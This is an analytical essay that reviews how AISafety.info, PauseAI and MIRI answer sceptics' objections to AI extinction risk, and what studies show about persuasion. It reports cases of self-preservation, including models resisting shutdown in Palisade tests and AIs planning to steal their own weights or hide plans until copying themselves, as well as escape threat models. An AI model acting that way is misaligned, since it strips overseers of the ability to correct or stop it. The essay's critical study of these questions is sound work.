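Volunteers and paid writers produce AISafety.info's text. In *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding application from about 2023, the team describes five to ten people working remotely, with Miles in charge of quality. Two funders had given it about $100,000 for three-month writing fellowships. In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal, the team says it had cut its spending from $12,000 a month to $6,000, was down to a "skeleton crew", and had raised $395 of the $40,000 it wanted.

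AISafety.info's guide for a weekend writing event in June 2023 describes how a question becomes an entry. A writer picks a question from a shared list, or proposes a new one, and drafts a few paragraphs in a Google document. An AI may write the first draft if the writer marks it as AI-written and knows the subject well enough to catch anything the AI made up. Other volunteers comment on the draft. When the writer is confident in it, the project's reviewers are asked to look at it, and the answer can then go live. Readers can request an answer through the search box, and an edit button on each published answer opens its source document, where they can leave corrections.

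This process has improved at least one entry. When the team posted its answer on when experts expect human-level AI, a reader objected that it used only half of a survey. The survey's researchers had asked some people when AI would outperform humans at all tasks, and others when it would outperform them at all occupations. The first group's answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 and the second group's a 50% chance by 2116, but the team had reported only the earlier date. The entry now gives both dates and a combined median of 2073.

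The revision didn't extend to the rest of the site. Another AISafety.info entry, *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term*, still states that surveys "consistently" give a better than even chance of general AI before 2060. Contradictions like this are hard to avoid with 300 answers and a very small staff. Keeping each survey result in one place and having every entry draw on it would help.

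Who reviews the entries is a harder problem. AISafety.info's team promises in *What is this site about?* to represent all the major positions among AI safety researchers when they disagree. This policy is better than PauseAI's, but it covers disagreements among people who mostly think the danger is real. Unlike a Community Note, an AISafety.info entry doesn't need approval from anyone on the other side, so the reviewers may not notice if it misstates a sceptic's view.

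### Threads for beginners and a chatbot for the rest

The team also ran the beginners' threads, because many newcomers find it intimidating to ask basic questions among experts. The organisers told people that linking to an existing entry was a good, low-effort way to help, and suggested making answers a little longer than the question required so that they would suit later readers too. Both suggestions make sense for building an FAQ, but they conflict with writing for the person who asked.

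The threads could also show disagreements among people worried about AI that a single entry might hide. In one, a newcomer asked why people so rarely explain how AI would kill everyone. One member said he hadn't got around to writing it up. Others didn't want to publish ideas that a person could carry out, or thought the details hardly mattered because a cleverer AI would find a way that nobody had considered. A computational physicist replied that sceptics need a realistic scenario, and that the popular one involving microscopic robots wasn't.

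AISafety.info has a chatbot for questions that nobody has written an answer to. The site's page *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* explains that the chatbot first looks for a matching human-written answer and shows it if there is one. Otherwise it searches a collection of AI safety writing for relevant passages and has a language model summarise them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The reader sees the summary with links to the sources. According to the developers' post *AI Safety Chatbot*, the collection includes books, papers and blog posts, and software regularly adds new articles from sources the developers have chosen.

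This is a sensible compromise between fixed pages and chatbots. People can check the common answers in advance, and readers can check the rest through the links, which matters because the team admits that the chatbot sometimes makes things up. But the chatbot can turn a personal question into a canned answer. If the engineer explains why her models have never resisted being switched off, and the software matches her message to the standard question about off switches, she gets the same page as everyone else. A sceptic who asks about the case against AI risk may also get a summary of safety researchers' account of that case, unless the collection includes enough writing by sceptics.

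AISafety.info's *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), a set of slides, quotes someone who offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could get everyone quickly through "the bad alignment bingo", meaning the bad ideas that beginners keep proposing. This person wanted to save time on those ideas rather than make newcomers feel welcome. It's easy to sympathise with people who have heard the same ideas many times, but someone who suspects that the other side sees her objection as just another familiar mistake would be right in this case.

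### The supplement to the book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on earth will die. They define superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. MIRI's communications team assembled an online supplement to the book. In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the supplement has a page for each chapter, with answers to common questions and longer background discussions that didn't fit in the book. Readers can use a form to submit questions it doesn't cover.

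The supplement is far longer than the book. Soares's May 2025 post *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (So8res, 2025) gives the book's length as about 60,000 words. MIRI expected the supplement to have between 150,000 and 300,000, according to a call for translators, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (yams, 2025). At 250 words a minute, that would take ten to twenty hours to read. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to read it from end to end, and each question has its own web address. A person who recommends the supplement can therefore link to the relevant page, unlike someone who says "read the Sequences".

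Some of the most obvious questions are missing from the online supplement because the book answers them. The page for chapter 6, MIRI's *We'd Lose*, lists several of these, including how an AI could threaten anyone when it's stuck inside a computer, which may well be the first thing a sceptic asks. MIRI has good reason not to repeat the book, but a sceptic is unlikely to buy it to find out why the other side thinks he's wrong.

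### "AGI is far away"

PauseAI, AISafety.info and MIRI all respond to the objection that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is a long way off. A good response would be up to date, state the objection as the people who hold it would, and acknowledge what nobody knows. It would also give a positive explanation, which serves much the same purpose on an open question as a replacement fact does in correcting a myth.

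A commenter under the forum post *The basic argument for AI safety* puts the objection well. Superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance that it arrives in any particular one is very small. To answer that, a writer has to explain why the present decade is unusual. Suppose the commenter starts with a 1% chance for this decade, and that the progress and investment we now see would be 20 times more likely just before superintelligence than at other times. These figures are invented, but they give:

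(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.17

Multiplying the odds by 20 raises the chance from 1% to about 17%. The two sides could then argue about the factor of 20, which is the number they disagree on.

PauseAI's entry "We'll have a long time to prepare" fairly reports that sceptics point to failed predictions and the limits of current systems. It replies that AI capabilities have grown "exponentially in many subfields", but doesn't name a subfield or give a figure. It also doesn't explain why the earlier predictions failed or why the current ones are better. Its best point is that safety research needs plenty of time even if AGI is distant.

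PauseAI's *FAQ* has a better answer, which begins by admitting that nobody knows, but it also shows how quickly such pages go out of date. PauseAI writes that "just three years ago" people expected an AI to pass the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in 2055, and that one passed in April 2023. The phrase was presumably accurate when PauseAI wrote it, but a reader in December 2026 would take it to mean late 2023, when an AI had already passed. Giving the year would have avoided this.

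AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* consists mainly of forecasts, with dates and names. The writers warn that these are speculative, concern different kinds of AI, and overrepresent people who expect AGI soon, since they are more likely to study AI safety. This is by far the most careful of the three answers. It still opens by saying that human-level AI is "likely to arrive in your lifetime", but whether that is true depends on the reader's age. In 2073, the combined survey median, a reader who is 30 now would be 77 and one who is 50 would be 97.

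A list of forecasts also gives the commenter no reason to change his mind, because he can reply that the experts have ignored his argument. AISafety.info's 2025 article on why human-level AI may come soon does give reasons. Within a few years, AI went from answering high-school questions to answering PhD-level ones in science, mathematics and programming. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and nobody has identified a missing ingredient that most researchers agree on. A sceptic could dispute any of these reasons, but they are specific to this decade.

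MIRI argues in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that nobody can know the date. It notes that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years. It adds that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it's far away. This is a good answer to anyone who is sure that AGI is distant, but it's less useful against the commenter, who gave a low probability and didn't claim to be sure.

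The writers also argue that progress keeps surprising the experts. Skilled forecasters, for example, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date for general AI fell rapidly, but their figures stop in 2023. AISafety.info's current entry and an older version of it supply two later figures, for what appears to be the same question:

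| Date of forecast | Expected year of general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 10 |
| June 2024 | 2031 | 7 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 8 |

By July 2025 the estimate had stopped falling, at least for a while, and had risen slightly. One small rise doesn't show that progress had slowed, and the forecasters had still cut 16 years from their estimate since 2021. But MIRI published the supplement with the book in September 2025 without the later figures, and a sceptic who looks them up may wonder why. AISafety.info also tells readers that forecasts have generally been getting shorter, although its own Metaculus figure had just lengthened.

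None of the three answers is fully up to date. Those from AISafety.info and MIRI cover developments only up to about July 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. One of the forecasts in AISafety.info's answer, from the researcher Andrew Critch, gave a 45% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, which is now less than four weeks away.

| | States the objection fairly | Positive explanation | Concedes uncertainty | Up to date |
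|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's page | Partly | Thin | A little, then "inevitable" | No dated evidence |
| AISafety.info | Not stated | In a separate article | Yes, in detail | To July 2025 |
| MIRI | Mostly as overconfident media claims | Past surprises | Yes about timing, no about the danger | To July 2025 |

A better entry could combine them in about a hundred words. Under the heading "Is AGI far away?", it would say that nobody knows, and that some people think it is because earlier predictions failed and any one decade is unlikely to be the right one. It would give two or three reasons to think this decade is different, and the strongest reason to doubt that. It would report the survey dates of 2047 and 2116, explain why they are so far apart, and add that even a few decades may not be long if the safety problem is hard.

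### Is powerful AI "inevitable at some point"?

PauseAI concludes its answer on timing by claiming that "continued progress makes powerful AI systems inevitable at some point". It sounds like common sense, but it doesn't follow. Progress can continue forever without reaching a given level. Suppose AI improves by 10 points this year, 5 next year, 2.5 the year after, and so on:

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

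If AI improved every year but never gained more than 20 points in total, dangerous AI that was 25 points away would never arrive. There is no particular reason to think that AI progress works like this, and Alexander reasonably asks why the ceiling should be at the human level. But an argument about where the ceiling is would need evidence about AI, and PauseAI doesn't offer any here.

PauseAI also writes in its FAQ that "AGI is not inevitable", because it requires highly paid engineers, a complex supply chain for hardware, and a public that lets companies go ahead. Both statements can be true. Powerful AI will come if progress continues, but people could stop that progress. PauseAI presumably means this, since campaigning for a pause would make little sense if nothing could prevent powerful AI. But someone who follows a link to only the first page will see the word "inevitable" and may reasonably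 conclude that a pause is hopeless.

MIRI makes a similar prediction but gives more support for it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their reasons: companies are openly trying to build it and stand to profit, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics prevents silicon minds from surpassing biological ones. These are good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but the last shows only that superintelligence is possible. Plenty of possible things never get built, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

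A better wording for both groups would be "If companies keep making AI more capable and nobody stops them, we expect it to become powerful enough to be dangerous." This presents the claim as a prediction and leaves room for their policy.

### "We could switch it off"

The engineer's objection was partly about switching AI off, and PauseAI has no entry on that. Apart from its entry on goals, the closest is "AI will not have uncontrolled power", where PauseAI replies that AI "will likely far surpass human control eventually" but gives readers who doubt this no reason to believe it.

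AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* uses the analogy of a parent who loves their child but doesn't care at all about their own life. The parent would still resist being killed, because a dead parent can't protect a child. Similarly, an AI could resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving its goal, even if it didn't fear death or feel anything. The analogy is clear and answers people who think only a living thing could want to survive.

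The next step is weaker. The writers state that an AI would succeed in avoiding the off switch "if it is capable enough", which is true almost by definition. Some sceptics object that either the AI is so powerful that no safety measure could work, or it's an ordinary machine with an ordinary off switch. The entry doesn't address the cases in between, such as an AI that people could easily switch off if they knew its plans, but that behaves well enough to give them no reason to.

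The most useful sentence for the engineer is in a footnote, where AISafety.info concedes that some modern language models are arguably corrigible, meaning that they work with human attempts to correct them. That is close to what she said. If the writers had put it at the top, she would have seen straight away that they accept her experience and are worried about more powerful systems with goals of their own. The document behind the entry lists other phrasings of the question, such as "Why not just make an off switch for the AI?", but none from someone who has worked with AI and seen no resistance.

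The entry also describes no experiments, though several now exist. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes Palisade Research studies in which some models resisted shutdown. Adding one would make the entry more current, provided the writers explained how artificial the test was.

MIRI's *Can we just pull the plug?* focuses on the people who would have to do the unplugging. The most powerful models run in company data centres, and companies don't like to turn off something that makes money. A clever AI would also hide its plans until it had copied itself elsewhere. The point about companies is easy for a sceptic to accept because it requires no belief in superintelligence, and neither of the other groups makes it.

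But MIRI is less fair to the people it is answering. It reports that companies have caught AIs planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and have found excuses to dismiss each incident. One of these supposed excuses is "surely this only happened because of the contrived test set-up!" The exclamation mark makes the objection sound foolish, but it can be a serious one. If researchers have told a model to reach a goal at all costs, it's reasonable to ask whether it would do the same in ordinary use. MIRI also makes a slip in the next paragraph, where it writes that "the only thing preventing escape is a bump in AI capabilities" when it must mean the absence of one.

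### What Kraus thinks the book leaves open

Kraus reviewed the book for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, and often cites the supplement. He thinks the book's case depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how hard it is to align a superintelligence's goals with human interests, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

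Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on analogies with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security to argue that alignment is difficult. In the supplement, they admit that some comparisons make alignment look easier, and then list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy, and points out that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence would have developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

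He thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the supplement that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. If that were literally true, Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't tell that the current proposals are wrong. They probably mean that people can spot many bad proposals but can't confirm a good one before it matters. That is more plausible, but AI could still help by finding flaws.

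Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win, because intelligence is not the same as power. AI companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could monitor more powerful ones. There may be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and some might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents could cooperate with one another. But this reply assumes that alignment is very hard. If it is only moderately hard, people might be able to keep some agents on their side, and a misaligned AI would be less certain to win.

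Kraus's third question concerns the years before superintelligence. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by the time it finishes training. Its makers do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus finds this implausible. He has a point about regulation, since Europe already has its AI Act, though the Act may not be good enough.

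The supplement responds to such hopes with the claim that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus notes that establishing this would take another book. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger argument against relying on lessons from earlier systems. Every AI that people can safely test is too weak to kill everyone, so a safety method that works on it may fail on the first AI that is strong enough. Kraus accepts that this could happen, but only if AI crosses some threshold suddenly. If it improves gradually, each generation could help people make the next one safe.

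He also reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. If that conclusion requires the pessimistic answer to all three of Kraus's questions, then the three probabilities, each assuming the previous answers, must multiply to at least 0.995. On average each would have to be:

0.995^(1/3) ≈ 0.998

It's hard to see how anyone could be 99.8% sure how governments will react to an event that has never happened. The same arithmetic is less reassuring for sceptics than they might expect, because someone who puts each answer at only 50% still gets a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. Kraus himself thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

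### The charge of unfalsifiability

In one of the best-known replies to warnings about extinction, his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the warnings unscientific and asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make the charge of unfalsifiability against Yudkowsky and Soares in the title of their essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which 80,000 Hours lists among critiques of the book.

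It is fair to ask whether any AI behaviour would count against MIRI's theory, because MIRI's answer on pulling the plug can make it look as though none would. MIRI counts an AI's plan to steal its own weights as a warning sign, but also holds that an AI that behaves well may be biding its time.

Whether that's a real problem depends on how much weight each result gets. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has dangerous goals. A dangerous model would behave well in a test 60% of the time, because it often hides its goals, and a harmless one would behave well 90% of the time. Then:

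chance of danger after good behaviour = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

chance of danger after bad behaviour = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. If seeing bad behaviour should raise our estimate of the danger, seeing good behaviour should lower it, even if only slightly. MIRI can consistently believe that an AI might hide its goals, but it can't consistently treat every bad result as a warning and give good results no weight.

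Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that tests on today's models are weak evidence about a superintelligence that hides its goals much better. That may be true, but bad behaviour in today's models would then be weaker evidence too. Their comparison with Szilard is more helpful. Physicists had to build a nuclear bomb to test the prediction that it would destroy a city, but they could test for the chain reaction first, and did. People can also test parts of the claims about AI early, such as whether models resist being switched off without being told to resist. An entry that listed some of these tests, with the results that would make the authors less worried, would answer Andreessen better than any entry in the three collections discussed here.

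Andreessen's case doesn't do well by the standards applied to the FAQs. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that it can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. That is at least a positive explanation, but it doesn't state the other side's view fairly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chess engine "wants" to win only in the sense that it reliably acts to bring about a win, which doesn't require life. Andreessen also concedes almost nothing, and his essay predates most of the shutdown experiments. If AI can't have goals because it isn't alive, no experiment could show that it does, which makes his argument as hard to falsify as the one he criticises.

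*I just can't agree with AI safety. Why am I wrong?*, a forum post by a little-known sceptic, treats AISafety.info fairly by quoting its introduction before replying. The introduction lists feats by AI, such as playing Go, writing code and modelling protein folding. The post objects that no single system can do them all, and that none could escape "alt+f4", the keyboard shortcut that closes a program. It also claims that AI systems can only ever perform one task, which is mistaken, since an ordinary chatbot can write both prose and code. But its first objection has some merit, because AISafety.info had listed the achievements of several separate systems as if they belonged to one thing called AI.

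A reader at the soft launch made a related complaint about the introduction, which said that AI was growing "increasingly capable". The reader asked, "Capable of what? What kind of systems?" The team agreed that it could add some text and links. One sentence naming a system and what it can do could resolve both complaints, which suggests that it's worth having strangers read an entry before anyone sends it to an opponent.

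### No published evidence about readers

PauseAI, AISafety.info and MIRI don't appear to have published any measurements of how their answers affect readers. When someone on a funding site asked how AISafety.info helps its users, a team member replied that the site had had 15,000 visitors in the past 30 days, but added that this figure wasn't very informative about the longer term. The team planned to show visitors different versions of the site to find out which made information easier to take in and share. Even if it ran this test, more sharing wouldn't necessarily mean that readers understood the information better.

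The evidence for the supplement's approach is mostly anecdotal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that people notice when a speaker hides their real worry behind a milder one, such as deepfakes. Soares describes dinners where others raised the danger of terrorists using AI, and an elected official said he was more afraid of a superintelligence wiping everyone out. But officials who accept a dinner invitation about AI are not typical readers, and these were conversations rather than web pages. Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that blunt and moderate campaigners each believe the style they prefer is also more persuasive.

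Yudkowsky and Soares quote an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. He remains sceptical that AI is heading towards human extinction, but he admits that this may be a failure of his imagination and thinks their proposals deserve serious consideration. He seems to have understood the argument without accepting it, and a good FAQ should be able to produce that kind of result. But he is only one person, and published endorsements leave out readers who gave up.

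AISafety.info could get better evidence quite cheaply. On Skeptical Science, about 0.73% of the visitors who saw the pop-up answered both questions. At that rate, 15,000 visitors a month would give:

15,000 × 0.0073 ≈ 110 complete responses a month

That is about 1,300 a year, if traffic has stayed steady. The team could show half of these people the entry on off switches and the other half an unrelated page, then ask everyone to explain in their own words why an AI might resist being switched off. It could also ask sceptics whether the entry described their objection fairly. Some evidence comes from the audience at a Harvard event for the book, but people who attend an event have already agreed to listen.

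## What happens when people hear AI risk arguments answered

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the argument of his and Yudkowsky's book at Harvard, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put objections to him. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and people who work on AI safety, so the audience heard something like a spoken FAQ. He asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align than older kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

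Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how people's estimates changed. Before and after the event, they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and 6 went down. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

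| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, the smallest increase possible, because people chose from seven ranges and the midpoint of the next range up was 20 points higher.

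Luck can't explain the result for the newcomers. Nine of them changed their answer and all nine went up. If up and down had been equally likely, the chance of that would be:

(1/2)^9 = 1/512

This doesn't tell us why the audience's numbers went up. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people, having just listened to Soares for an hour, may have felt that a higher number was expected of them. No control group heard a different talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Only two of the experts changed their numbers, and two people would both move down by chance a quarter of the time.

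Kestin and Soares also didn't survey anyone between the talk and the conversation, so they can't tell whether hearing objections answered had any effect beyond that of hearing the argument. They didn't ask people to explain the argument either, so the rise could reflect better understanding or just a persuasive speaker.

### Experiments with short messages

An informal poll described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closer to separating the effect of an argument from the effect of the answers to it. AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, showed Americans one of eleven short arguments each and asked for their estimate of the risk before and after. In the first round, counterarguments were printed below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. AI Impacts then left out the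 counterarguments. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

So a campaign group that publishes counterarguments may lower its readers' concern. That isn't a failure if the counterarguments are good, but it gives campaigners a motive to leave them out. However, the first round was small, and the rounds took place separately, so their participants may have differed in other ways.

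The poll also gives reason to be wary of asking readers whether an argument convinced them. As a control, AI Impacts told some people that AI might threaten humanity and then argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated this argument the third most compelling of the eleven.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates of extinction risk. A commenter on the post offered a plausible reason. Participants read that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, but their own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who has guessed 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate. Writers who quote the expert surveys to show that the danger is real may therefore be reassuring some readers.

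In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three much larger randomized experiments, with 10,800 people in total. Participants read either no headlines or five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

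Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether these headlines would reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, as the distraction objection predicts. They found no consistent evidence of such a reduction. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the next and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

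An FAQ entry could answer part of Marcus's complaint with this evidence that reading about extinction doesn't stop the public from worrying about present harms. The rest of the complaint is about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money. An experiment with five headlines can't show how years of coverage have affected them.

Campaigners, by contrast, want to know what will make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw random sets of four and picked the most and least compelling message in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers, some of whom work for a group that campaigns on AI, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

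That goes further than the method allows, because it only ranks messages against one another and doesn't measure how many people any theme would move. Each theme also had only three messages, and the researchers found that one odd message, about an AI therapist, had lowered the average for mental health. A message that wins petition signatures can also be a poor answer to an objection. If the engineer asks why an AI would resist being switched off, she will reasonably conclude that nobody read her question if the reply is about jobs.

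Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the readings clearly changed what the experts believed.

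Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups of that size, Field could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so he may have missed modest effects. The experts' comments are more informative. One complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph", and said that no trend has to continue. Unlike the reading, a person could have answered that objection.

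Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial in which an AI discusses extinction risk with sceptics, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. The experiment would be easy to set up, but facts accounted for most of the persuasion in those dialogues, and it isn't clear that disagreements about AI risk depend on facts to the same extent.

### Months of argument between forecasters and experts

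An hour's talk or a short reading may be too little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament that gave people who disagreed much longer, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 169 people exchanged arguments about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The organisers rewarded them for predicting accurately and for giving explanations that helped others predict better.

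The experts and the superforecasters didn't change each other's views much. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't met the arguments before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. To test explanations like this, the institute ran a second project, limited to AI, in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the institute in 2024, as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median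 sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap therefore shrank by about five points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate. The sceptics' arguments may have had little to do with that change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute had also picked people for how strongly they disagreed, so regression to the mean could have narrowed the gap slightly.

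This stubbornness also appears in debates outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

Poor understanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the worried group's own account, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because someone who thinks disaster requires a long chain of events will multiply the probabilities and get a small chance of disaster, while someone who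 thinks survival requires such a chain will get a small chance of survival.

The two groups agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it very likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. PauseAI, AISafety.info and MIRI all offer an entry on why AGI isn't far away, but it would not have helped persuade these sceptics. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as halving the population or making most people miserable, compared with 40% in the worried group.

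The groups still disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The sceptics were also warier of theoretical arguments with many steps.

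Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 points by only about 1.2 points on average.

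An example in the report by Rosenberg and colleagues shows what a fairly informative crux does to a sceptic. Suppose she puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a particular alarming discovery. If it happens she will go up to 3.37%, and if it doesn't she will go down to 0.41%:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

The average of the estimates she might hold after seeing the evidence has to equal her present estimate, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate, she should have raised it already. Even after the alarming discovery, she would be far below the worried group's 20%. If evidence that strong would leave most of the disagreement in place, an FAQ entry is unlikely to remove it.

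### The forecasts compared with events

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%.

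Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. There was also almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and how large they thought the long-term risks were. The results therefore don't show that the experts are also right about extinction.

The experts' better record is a reason to give more weight to their views on the speed of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about the chance of extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 project already expected powerful AI this century and still put the risk near 0.1%, so faster progress would not necessarily worry them. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

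### Which premises an entry could settle

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the points where people's arguments about AI diverge. They used several AI models to break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman Podcast into premises. Their September 2026 revision lists five types. Factual premises describe what is or was the case, forecasts describe what will be, causal premises explain how one thing leads to another, definitional premises fix the meaning of a term, and evaluative premises judge something good or bad.

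The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where each disagreement began. On existential risk, 40% of these starting points were causal and 26% were forecasts. Only 19% were factual, although facts made up 39% of the premises. Evaluative premises accounted for 11%. Two human reviewers accepted without reservation 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but they did not check the later steps, in which the models compared people. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, so the percentages are rough.

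One of the worked comparisons is between Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Yampolskiy, co-author of *AI Risk Skepticism*. They are about as far apart as two people can be. Field quotes estimates of the risk from them of under 1% and 99%. LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Here are some of their premises, with what an FAQ entry could do about each:

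| Premise | Type | What an entry could do |
|---|---|---|
| Language models add little to what search engines already offer someone making a bioweapon (LeCun) | Factual | Report tests, naming the model and date |
| Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy) | Factual | Confirm it, or give a counterexample |
| Controlling superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) | Definitional | Explain how strict a standard this sets |
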